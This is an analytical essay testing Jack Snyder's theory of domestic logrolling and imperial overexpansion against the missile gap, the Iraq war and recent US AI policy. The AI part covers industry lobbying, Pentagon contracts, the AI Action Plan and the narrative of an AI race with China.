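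*Stuck Onshore* (2024) explains why American troops stayed in Europe when Washington had planned to bring them home. The plan required European allies to build up their own forces to replace them. But a country that starts to arm may be attacked by a powerful neighbour before it is ready, so allies who feared such an attack had reason to obstruct the plan. If this is right, the American commitment to Europe lasted partly because of the allies' fears. This explanation does not cover why the United States also took on so much in Asia.

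### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The episode is a good test of threat inflation because US intelligence agencies wrote down their forecasts, and satellites soon showed how wrong those forecasts were. In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on how many launchers the Soviet Union would have by mid-1961, so their joint estimate recorded separate figures.

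| Estimate | Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, August 1960 | 200 |
| CIA forecast, August 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast, August 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number | about 4 |

The forecasts followed the services' interests. The Air Force, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, gave the highest figure. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Contractors and politicians were also involved. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, insisted that even the official estimates were too low. He relied on Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 campaign for president.

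But interest explains only part of the error, and much of it was honest error caused by Soviet secrecy. The Air Force's forecast was four times the Army and Navy's, but theirs was still about twelve times the true number. The CIA had no missiles to buy and was still wrong by a factor of nearly forty. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, its leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production, and American analysts could see little of the country until satellites began photographing it in August 1960.

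The services were not logrolling over the estimate either, since they contradicted one another in writing. Later events fit Snyder's theory better. The claim of a missile gap had helped win support for the Minuteman programme. Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, yet the administration sped up its missile programmes, and the country went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. There was also a reasonable military case for Minuteman, though, because missiles in buried silos were harder to destroy than bombers on runways.

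### Is expansion abnormal?

Fareed Zakaria, then an international relations scholar, reviewed *Myths of Empire* in 1992. His main objection was that Snyder treats expansion as a disorder that needs a domestic cause. Zakaria argues that states want more influence as they grow richer, so Germany and Japan may have expanded for the same reason as other rising powers. According to the Foundation for Economic Education's review of his later book, Zakaria contrasts classical realism, in which nations expand whenever they can, with defensive realism, in which they expand when they see a threat.

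The charge is not decisive, because Snyder is explaining why states overexpand rather than why they expand at all. Growing wealth can explain why Germany wanted a navy, but it can't easily explain why Germany antagonised Britain, France and Russia together. Explaining Zakaria's own main case, the United States in the late nineteenth century, also requires domestic politics. The country expanded more slowly than its power grew, which Zakaria attributes to a weak federal government.

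Kapstein acknowledges realism's "explanatory and predictive failures" but calls Zakaria's review "penetrating". His references on Japan suggest that Zakaria's criticism is strongest in that case. If a country really lacks fuel and food, its leaders can exaggerate what conquest will achieve without inventing the shortage.

Legro and Moravcsik (1999) complain instead, in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, that the theory isn't realist. They argue that realism has to assume states' basic aims are fixed and explain behaviour by power. Snyder explains policy by small groups that profit at everyone else's expense, which makes his theory liberal in the academic sense that a state's aims come from its society. They trace the theory back to John Hobson, an English critic of imperialism, and to left-leaning German historians. They also quote Zakaria's remark that defensive realists use domestic politics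 "to do all the work".

Snyder wrote in the book that his domestic argument was "fully consistent with the defensive version of realism". By 2012 he was describing his essays since the book as broadly realist about power and interests and broadly liberal about political development. That largely concedes the point about labels, but it does little damage to his theory, since Legro and Moravcsik themselves praise its detail and call its empirical result important. Their criticism does matter for testing, because no evidence of domestic bargains could count against a realism broad enough to include them.

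### Few cases, hindsight and missing receipts

Snyder tried to get more evidence from five countries by comparing periods and groups within each. Even so, the two worst overexpanders, Germany and Japan, had more in common than late industrialization. Both were rising powers that thought their position insecure and expected the balance of power to shift towards their rivals. Snyder notes that German leaders wanted to fight Russia early in both world wars because they expected its army to grow stronger. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of cartelized politics from that of an insecure position.

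Hindsight is another danger, because a policy looks like overexpansion once it has failed. Mearsheimer's view of 1914 as a reasonable gamble shows how much that judgment depends on the odds one assigns. Snyder's definitions don't solve this problem. In the 2003 essay he places the limit where the costs of expansion "begin to rise sharply", which can happen even while the benefits still exceed them.

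His best defence is that people gave the warnings at the time. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who had unified Germany, refused his generals' requests for preventive war, which he compared to committing suicide from fear of death. He predicted that an attack would turn foreign opinion against Germany. Japanese planners also saw the flaws in their country's strategy. These warnings show that the evidence was available, though every government also receives warnings that turn out to be wrong.

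The evidence is weakest on whether the groups traded support. In Germany, parties voted for measures they disliked, and in the United States, Fordham can connect economic interests with votes. For the Japanese services, much of the evidence is the policy itself, which contained what each had wanted. But two agencies could also end up with both programmes without a trade, because neither could stop the other.

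### Iraq

Snyder returned to the theory when the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. His 2003 essay matched the Bush administration's arguments to the myths of earlier empires, but it did not identify groups that had traded support. It also praised American self-restraint, citing the administration's work through the United Nations in the autumn of 2002 and its caution over North Korea. The invasion began in March 2003, so democracy had not corrected the policy in time.

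Snyder, Shapiro and Bloch-Elkon (2009) give a fuller explanation in *Free hand abroad, divide and rule at home*. They argue that the immediate burdens of war looked manageable because the United States was so much stronger than anyone else. The real burdens were indirect and distant, so how leaders saw them could depend on ideology. In a 2011 reprint, they call "because it could" a glib answer to why America invaded, since a country that strong could choose many policies, including staying at home.

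The domestic part of their explanation is close to the opposite of a logroll, because the politicians gain by dividing potential opponents rather than by making concessions to win them over. In an early version, summarised by Farrell (2007) in *Democracy and Unipolarity*, Republicans needed a wedge issue, one that divides the other party's supporters, because most voters disliked Republican economic policies. Abortion was becoming less useful for this purpose, and national security replaced it after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

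Surveys then showed support for the war falling among everyone except a core of committed believers. Snyder and his co-authors took this as evidence that democratic correction was working, at least among Democrats and independents. Farrell points out that voters were reacting to failure. They might have rewarded a successful war of aggression.

In 2012 Snyder wrote that the arguments of *Myths of Empire* had proved "all too relevant" to the American response to September 11. That is fair for the arguments about myths and overreach, but not for the one about logrolling, because his own later work found another cause.

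### What a fair test needs

A test of the theory on a new case should first establish what each group wanted before the supposed bargain, using records that predate the threat the group later cites. The test should also be able to show that another explanation fits better, whether realism or something else. If analysts with nothing to gain make the same mistakes as the contractors, much of the exaggeration is honest error. If leaders win by dividing their opponents, or by frightening the public into supporting a plan they already had, the explanation is a form of domestic politics other than logrolling.

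The search for trades should include concessions on unrelated domestic policy, like those Fordham found. It should also include occasions when the same groups could have cooperated but refused, since a list of only successful alliances can make any neighbouring groups look like a coalition. Whether the policy has gone too far is a separate question. Answering it requires an estimate of costs that relies on what people could know at the time and accounts for the rival's likely response.

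An investigator may learn most when a programme's main justification fails, as the missile gap did in 1961. They can then see whether the programme shrinks and, if it doesn't, whether its supporters' new argument is better than the old one.

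## Which groups would form an AI coalition, and what have they exchanged?

At least nine American groups could gain from expansionist AI policy and have something to trade for it. No source lists them as possible partners in the kind of coalition Snyder describes, so the table is an inference from what each group sells, buys and lobbies for.

| Group | What it wants | What it can offer the others | What it could lose |
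|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Few binding rules, plentiful chips and power, government customers | The most capable models, lobbying and campaign money | Control over how customers use their models |
| Chipmakers | Open foreign markets, help with factories at home | Chips, investment, ways to track where chips go | Sales to China |
| Data-centre and energy builders | Fast permits, land, grid connections | Computing capacity, construction jobs | Money sunk in sites that nobody needs if demand falls |
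| Newer defence firms | Contracts that older firms would otherwise win | Software and drones that the military can use quickly | Favour, when the government changes |
| Older contractors | Large orders for ships, aircraft and missiles | Factories in many congressional districts | Their hold on upgrades and repairs |
| Venture investors | Public contracts that raise the value of their companies | Capital, and people willing to serve in government | Their stakes, if AI valuations collapse |
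| The Pentagon | The newest models, with no limits beyond the law | Money, data, the prestige of a military customer | Independence from a few suppliers |
| Intelligence agencies | Secure computing, knowledge of foreign AI | Warnings about threats, classified contracts | Credibility, if the warnings prove wrong |
| Export-control officials | Strict rules and the staff to enforce them | Protection from Chinese competitors | Influence, if a president bargains the controls away |

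AI companies earn their money in different ways. Nick Srnicek sorts them by strategy in his book *Silicon Empires* (2026), which Public Seminar (2026) reviewed. Amazon rents out data centres, so it can profit no matter who builds the best model. OpenAI tries to have the best model and attract as many users as possible. Google adapts AI tools to particular industries. Nvidia sells chips to all of them and is also courting foreign governments with a campaign for "sovereign AI", in which each country builds its own systems. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees the campaign as a way for Nvidia to rely less on a few large American customers.

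Builders of data centres and power stations need land, water and permits, and would need them even if China had no AI industry. Rivalry with China matters to the builders only as an argument for getting them sooner.

Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, depend on governments far more than OpenAI or Google do. Both entered the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's list of the hundred largest arms makers in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026). Anduril had arms revenues of $1.89 billion and Palantir $1.37 billion, and the two grew faster than any other company on the list. Together they earned less than 0.5% of the list's $766 billion. Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, fits partly in both groups because it works for the Pentagon and Meta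 bought nearly half of it in 2025. Older arms makers have also built their own AI units or invested in AI companies, which makes the groups even harder to separate.

Investors have followed military funding into defence start-ups. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, cites an estimate that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for all of 2024.

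The security agencies don't share one interest either. Export-control officials matter more when the rules are strict, but a Pentagon buyer who relies on rich private suppliers may want those suppliers to keep their foreign customers.

### Lobbying, budgets and contracts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the Washington watchdog POGO. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

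The newer companies are increasing their lobbying fastest. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times story. AI firms, executives and investors have also given more than $180 million to political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

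These sums show how hard the companies are trying to influence policy, but not whether they have partners. At least 99 bills on AI were before Congress, about half of them meant to limit harm, and a company facing such bills would hire lobbyists with or without partners. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group that wants more regulation, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

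Military spending on AI is much larger. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and soon afterwards the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army also awarded Anduril $100 million to lead a team of technology firms. An analyst quoted in Defense News' *Drones, AI and robotics challenge order of top 100 defense firms* (2025) expected Palantir and Anduril to grow rapidly and mentioned their strong relationships with the Trump administration.

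For the developers, $200 million is a small sum. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Developers therefore have much more at stake in regulation, electricity and chips than in military orders. A developer could give the Pentagon something it values highly and ask for help with domestic rules in return.

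The older contractors still get most of the money. Schwellenbach and Gordon (2026), in *Military Contractors Poised To Profit From $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget*, found 24 major weapons programmes for which the Pentagon wants to at least double annual spending. The main beneficiaries would be Lockheed Martin, Huntington Ingalls, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. The annual budget for one of the programmes, a new class of battleship, would rise by more than 1,200%.

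### How developers dropped their bans on military work

Until 2024 several large developers refused some or all military work. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. OpenAI prohibited users from applying its technology to "military and warfare" purposes.

OpenAI deleted that ban in January 2024. That November, Meta offered its Llama models to American national security agencies, and in February 2025 Google dropped its ban despite continuing staff protests. Anthropic also changed its policies to allow work with the military, according to Public Seminar.

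In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on defences against drones, and the $200 million contracts followed in July 2025. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that its networks, including classified ones, would carry Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI (Defense One, 2026). By then the Pentagon wanted developers to give up their remaining limits on military use as well as provide access, which led to a public dispute with Anthropic.

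AI Now points out that OpenAI increasingly defended its policy requests on security grounds, and even called a wider right to train AI on copyrighted work a security necessity. Having military customers can make such arguments more convincing. But there is no public evidence that a security agency supported OpenAI on copyright in return for its models. Developers that relaxed their bans on military use to win customers were making a sale rather than trading for political help, and they had started doing so under President Biden, well before the contracts of 2025.

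The war in Ukraine is another possible explanation. Bego argues that it showed military planners the value of cheap drones and commercial technology. The war gave the Pentagon a reason to seek out the developers, and it may have made military work more acceptable to them.

### People who have worked on both sides

Several officials who shape American AI policy came from the companies it affects. AI Now names David Sacks, a venture investor who became the White House's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, who left Scale AI to direct the White House science office. It also names Jacob Helberg of Palantir, whom Trump nominated for a senior economic post at the State Department. Helberg co-founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which has brought together technology executives and members of Congress since 2023 to counter Chinese influence on the American technology industry.

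The Pentagon's AI office has also hired from the private sector. Its head, Cameron Stanley, is an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, as had members of his team, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In June 2025 the Army commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as officers in its reserve. People have also moved from security agencies to technology firms. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024.

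Such career moves could make trades easier, because former colleagues can bargain informally. They could also make trades unnecessary, since an official who spent years in venture capital may sincerely believe that what helps start-ups helps the country, and support them without being offered anything in return. The moves alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. It would be more telling if an official's former employer gained at the expense of the official's own agency.

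### The Action Plan as a package

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which recommends more than 90 federal actions. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*, the Hill and Valley Forum hosted the launch with the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-presents. The recommendations in the table below come from the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an archive of AI policy. The other two columns are inferences.

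| Recommendation | Who gains most | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal federal rules that slow AI, and steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules | AI developers | State regulators, and people whom the rules protect |
| Spare data centres some environmental reviews and open federal land to them | Data-centre and energy builders | People who live near the sites |
| Continue grants for chip factories with fewer conditions | Chip manufacturers | Taxpayers |
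| Help groups of companies export complete American AI systems | Nvidia, cloud companies, AI developers | Taxpayers, if public loans go bad |
| Track advanced chips and control more of the parts in chipmaking machines | Export-control officials, intelligence agencies | Nvidia, makers of chipmaking machines |
| Automate military work and secure priority computing for emergencies | The Pentagon, cloud companies | Civilian customers, in an emergency |
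| Give federal employees access to leading models | AI developers | Taxpayers |

This resembles a logroll because most of the nine groups get something they want, while people outside the bargain bear most of the burden. The plan presents nearly all of the bargain as necessary for American leadership in AI.

But a planner who owed nobody any favours might have made much the same recommendations. A country that wants to lead in AI needs power stations, chips and a military that can use the technology. The plan can both promote and restrict AI exports without contradiction, because it offers American systems to friendly countries and denies them to adversaries. Several other recommendations serve no obvious coalition partner, including research into the inner workings of AI models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

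Chipmakers are the best place to look for a trade, because they would gain from the export programme and lose from the tracking and the new controls. If Nvidia had endorsed the controls in return for the export programme, that would be good evidence of a trade, but there is no public sign that it did. AI Now had found Nvidia and the software company Oracle "deeply unhappy" about earlier limits on chip exports.

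There was also less need for a bargain because the plan was a set of instructions from the White House to federal agencies and required no vote in Congress. A developer could get its item included by persuading the president's staff, without winning over the data-centre builders or anyone else, and each of the other groups could do the same separately. So the plan looks more like patronage, in which one patron rewards many clients, than like logrolling among the clients. The president did not need a majority, whereas even the organiser in Câmara and Eguia's model needed one for each bill.

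### Two AI measures and a defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year. Members regard it as a bill that has to pass, so they try to attach unrelated measures to it, which makes it a natural place for logrolling. In late 2025, attempts to attach two AI measures failed.

One proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI. Its supporters had already tried to add a ten-year ban on such regulation to that summer's tax and spending bill, using federal broadband money as leverage over the states. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*. Quartz attributes the defeat to hardline conservatives and AI companies like Anthropic, so AI developers were not united.

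In the autumn, supporters of a measure to block state AI laws tried to include it in the defence bill. They included Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce, according to S&P Global (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes "a powerful coalition of tech companies" backed by the White House's AI chief. On December 2, Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure.

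Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeat to the proposal, because Scalise and Cruz wanted to remove state rules without replacing them with a meaningful federal standard. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credits the opposition, which included state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. MacKenzie's organisation had campaigned against the measure and so had a reason to stress public resistance, but the two explanations are compatible, since the supporters were asking many people to give something up and offering them little in return. Skilled logrollers would have won over some of the opponents by offering them something, such as a federal law on child safety.

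The other measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have required Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, and Congress left it out. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win". It was ordinary lobbying, in which one firm, with the president's support, blocked a measure that threatened its sales. Those who wanted tighter limits moved on to another bill.

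The chip limits and the ban on state laws both failed, which suggests that the groups had no working bargain in Congress that autumn. In such a bargain, developers would have supported the chip limits, which might also have made chips easier for them to get, and members worried about China would have supported the ban on state laws. Each side would have got the measure it cared about more. Negotiators might have made a different trade by dropping both measures, but the reporting gives no sign of that.

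The military provisions passed without either measure, including the one the developers wanted. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a strong emphasis on rapid military adoption of AI and coordination with industry, along with some safeguards. If the Pentagon and the developers had been trading support, one would expect the Pentagon's allies in Congress to fight for the developers' measure.

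Trump then took up the developers' cause, so their useful ally was again the president rather than a security agency. A draft order circulating in November would have withheld leftover broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. After Congress released a defence bill without the ban, Trump announced plans for what he called a "ONE RULE" order, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025). He signed an order against state AI laws later in December, and the technology industry praised it, according to the bank UBS.

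### The Pentagon's January memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the defence department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, issued three memoranda on AI and related technology. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reviews them for contractors. The most relevant memorandum sets out the department's AI strategy.

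In that memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered officials to get the newest commercial models to military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that developers could not impose their own limits. He created a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend.

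In the memorandum, the Pentagon offered to keep buying developers' latest models if they gave up their say over how the military used them. Each side gave something up, so this was an exchange, but it covered only the terms of a sale. It would have been logrolling if the Pentagon had also promised to support the developers on another issue, such as state regulation, but the memorandum contains no such promise. Hegseth also announced the terms instead of negotiating them.

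A shared interest is easier to find. Hegseth planned to draw on the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that private companies were investing in AI, partly to give the armed forces more computing power. This could include new data centres on military land, according to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*. The Pentagon therefore benefits when companies can build data centres quickly, whether or not anyone has asked for its help. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes the strategy as an "intentional convergence" of military modernisation and economic competitiveness. That description does not show whether the strategy is sound policy or logrolling, because officials would probably describe it the same way in either case.

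Defense One notes that this was the department's third strategy in four years for speeding up AI. The Pentagon wanted more AI before Hegseth arrived, and before most developers were willing to sell it for military use.

Older contractors had reason to dislike part of the strategy. Hegseth ordered programme managers to make AI systems open enough for outside firms to connect new components "without prime contractor support". A prime contractor is the main company on a weapons project, and much of its profit can come from being the only company that can upgrade what it built. GovWin expects the change to weaken these monopolies.

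The same department was soon asking Congress to double spending on many of the older firms' largest programmes. Contractors may have accepted the loss of some control because the total budget was growing so fast. Japan's government likewise satisfied both its army and its navy in 1936. The US pattern fits Snyder's theory of logrolling better than any other in the military budget. But there is no direct evidence that anyone struck a deal, and the Pentagon may simply have wanted both kinds of weapon and had a president willing to pay for them.

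### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of several AI companies met Trump at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Trump also backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

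Under the accord, the companies avoided binding rules for the time being, and Trump could show that he had acted after a run of alarming safety failures. The accord left future laws possible, so he had not promised the companies permanent freedom from regulation.

An industry that accepts mild duties to avoid stricter ones is making a familiar bargain with government. This may be regulatory capture if the public would have been better off with binding rules. But no security agency signed the accord, and no signatory promised to support another group's programme. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed although Basu describes him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start", which suggests that he signed for the safety measures and still wanted more of them, not that he was supporting a policy he would otherwise oppose.

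### What the critics claim

AI Now makes the boldest claim, that the idea of an AI arms race with China brings American AI firms "patronage" from their government and protects them from regulation, because officials can treat a demand for accountability as a threat to the nation. In its view, the firms are becoming "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail". AI Now finds that many of the policies were already in place under Biden, including plans to expand data centres, wider government use of AI and limits on chip exports. Trump then removed most of the conditions that Biden had attached. An arrangement that depended on one president's favour should have weakened when another took office. The continuity is consistent with a lasting coalition, but a lasting threat from China could also explain it.

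In a 2024 report for Brown University's Costs of War project, the anthropologist Roberto González calculated that five large military and intelligence contracts with technology firms between 2018 and 2022 could be worth at least $53 billion together. He argues that venture capital and large technology companies are changing what the military buys. Because he describes industry's influence over one customer, his evidence supports lobbying or capture more directly than a trade between firms and agencies.

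Srnicek's version is closest to Snyder's because it begins with firms that want different things. Technology companies need the state to secure land, energy and minerals, and to overcome local opposition. But chipmakers and cloud companies favour open foreign markets, while start-ups like OpenAI depend more on a nationalist policy and want to keep foreigners away from advanced computing. Srnicek uses this division to explain why American policy on chip exports has been inconsistent. Public Seminar describes the result as a "fragile and transient compact" between technology companies and the state. Snyder's partners settle their differences by adopting everyone's programme, whereas Srnicek's factions keep fighting, and policy changes when a different side gets the president's support.

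Srnicek observes that from late 2020 the Chinese government fined technology companies, refused mergers and blocked a $34 billion share sale by the finance company Ant Group. A company that the state can treat this way has little to bargain with. If logrolling shapes Chinese AI policy, it is more likely to happen among ministries, provinces and the military than between the state and private firms.

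Bego uses the term "patriotic tech" for the way commercial AI companies have become part of national defence and present themselves as serving their government's aims. She warns that companies and armed forces could come to depend on each other in "a powerful tech-military complex", but such dependence wouldn't require any trading of favours. She does describe a drawback that Snyder would recognise. Foreign governments that see American AI firms as an arm of the American military have a reason to build or buy alternatives.

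### How well the evidence matches a logroll

None of these writers checks for the four signs of a logroll, but their evidence can be compared with those signs. The groups do want different things. Nvidia wants foreign customers, energy companies want permits, the Pentagon wants unrestricted models, and shipbuilders want battleships, so a single shared interest could not explain all their demands.

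There is much less evidence that any group has supported a programme it would otherwise have opposed or ignored. OpenAI's preference for limits on foreign access, as Srnicek describes it, serves OpenAI's own interests. Nvidia fought the limits in the defence bill. The developers dropped their bans on military work and got contracts for it, which is a purchase rather than a trade of political support. The older contractors' silence about open systems might be a favour, but they may also be silent because they expect to keep their monopolies anyway. A stronger case would need something like a defence contractor lobbying against state AI laws, or a developer using its political influence to support the battleship.

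The total is large, and probably more than any one group asked for. It is also incomplete, since Congress refused both AI measures in late 2025, and the president's staff could have assembled the rest by listening to each group separately. How the groups behave when they lose their patron could show whether this was patronage or logrolling. Under patronage, each group would have to look after itself, while logrolling partners would defend one another's programmes in Congress because each would expect to need the others later.

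The groups and their allies in government also share a justification. Both the Action Plan and Hegseth's memorandum present their measures as necessary to win a race. In Snyder's theory, the justification must also hide a drawback, usually the rival's reaction. Hegseth described speed as the way to stay ahead, and the unclassified text does not discuss whether China might speed up in response. Readers would not expect a full assessment of China in a procurement directive, and the memorandum's classified annexes might contain one. Still, Bego, who has no programme to defend, expects the close ties between AI companies and the military to increase distrust and division between countries.

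## Who spread the story of an AI race with China, and does it work as a myth?

The race narrative is the argument most of these groups share. In *When the Chips are Down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced how technology companies used it to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu based much of her magazine article for Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, on the paper. She follows the narrative through advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress, and adds interviews with China specialists.

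A history like this can establish who used the argument, when, and what they were asking for at the time, but it is weaker evidence of their motives. Because it collects occasions when people mentioned China, it also can't show how often they asked for the same things using other arguments.

Transformer, which Hashim edits, is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist, and it paid for research groups that helped to shape export controls under President Biden. Liu discloses the funding and criticises the ideas that those groups helped to spread.

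### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

According to Liu, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that put the contest on a par with the space race.

The same year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's opinion, but an intelligence official is better placed than most to judge a claim about a secret Chinese programme.

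Some researchers objected to the language of a race from the start. In November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) discussed the risks of such rhetoric in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh had therefore opposed the narrative for more than eight years when he and his colleagues published their history of it.

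In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Liu describes as a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government.

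Defence officials and companies used the argument to ask for money and cooperation. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he called on technology firms to work with the military. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

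The 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI is the document that most resembles one of Snyder's packages. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission. The commissioners wrote that China's progress "should concern all Americans". They recommended more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The report thus gave the programmes of researchers, AI companies, the armed services and export-control officials a single justification. Liu says that industry insiders filled the commission. But people who took the threat seriously could have made the same recommendations without trading support, and the makers of chipmaking machines stood to lose from the export controls.

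In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, some senior officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would keep its lead permanently. They then aimed to stop China from building it first.

Opponents of regulation used the same argument. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had written in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but its opponents had other arguments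 too, so the veto doesn't show that the China argument persuaded him.

The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and wider government use of AI.

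Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The goal of winning the race can now be used to justify opposite policies. For Biden's officials, winning meant reaching AGI first, so they tried to deny China chips. David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell American technology widely. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

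The Minuteman programme continued after its justification, the missile gap, was discredited. By contrast, the slogan of an AI race survived, but a new administration reversed part of the policy it had been used to support. Snyder's theory requires an argument that holds a coalition's partners together. The AI race slogan does this less well because each side in the dispute over chips can use it against the others.

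### Did companies lead or follow?

Liu's title gives Silicon Valley most of the credit for spreading the story. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, partly supports her. It finds that industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries and tied American values to unrestricted AI development, and that several senators then made the same connection. But this doesn't establish that the witnesses persuaded them, because some of the senators may have held the view already.

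The literature review *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* puts more weight on governments. It attributes the narrative largely to securitisation, meaning that officials and commentators came to treat AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses. It also reports critics' complaints that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and promotes commercial interests. Liu's own chronology begins with a Chinese government plan, and in one of its early episodes a defence secretary appeals to companies that had been reluctant to help him.

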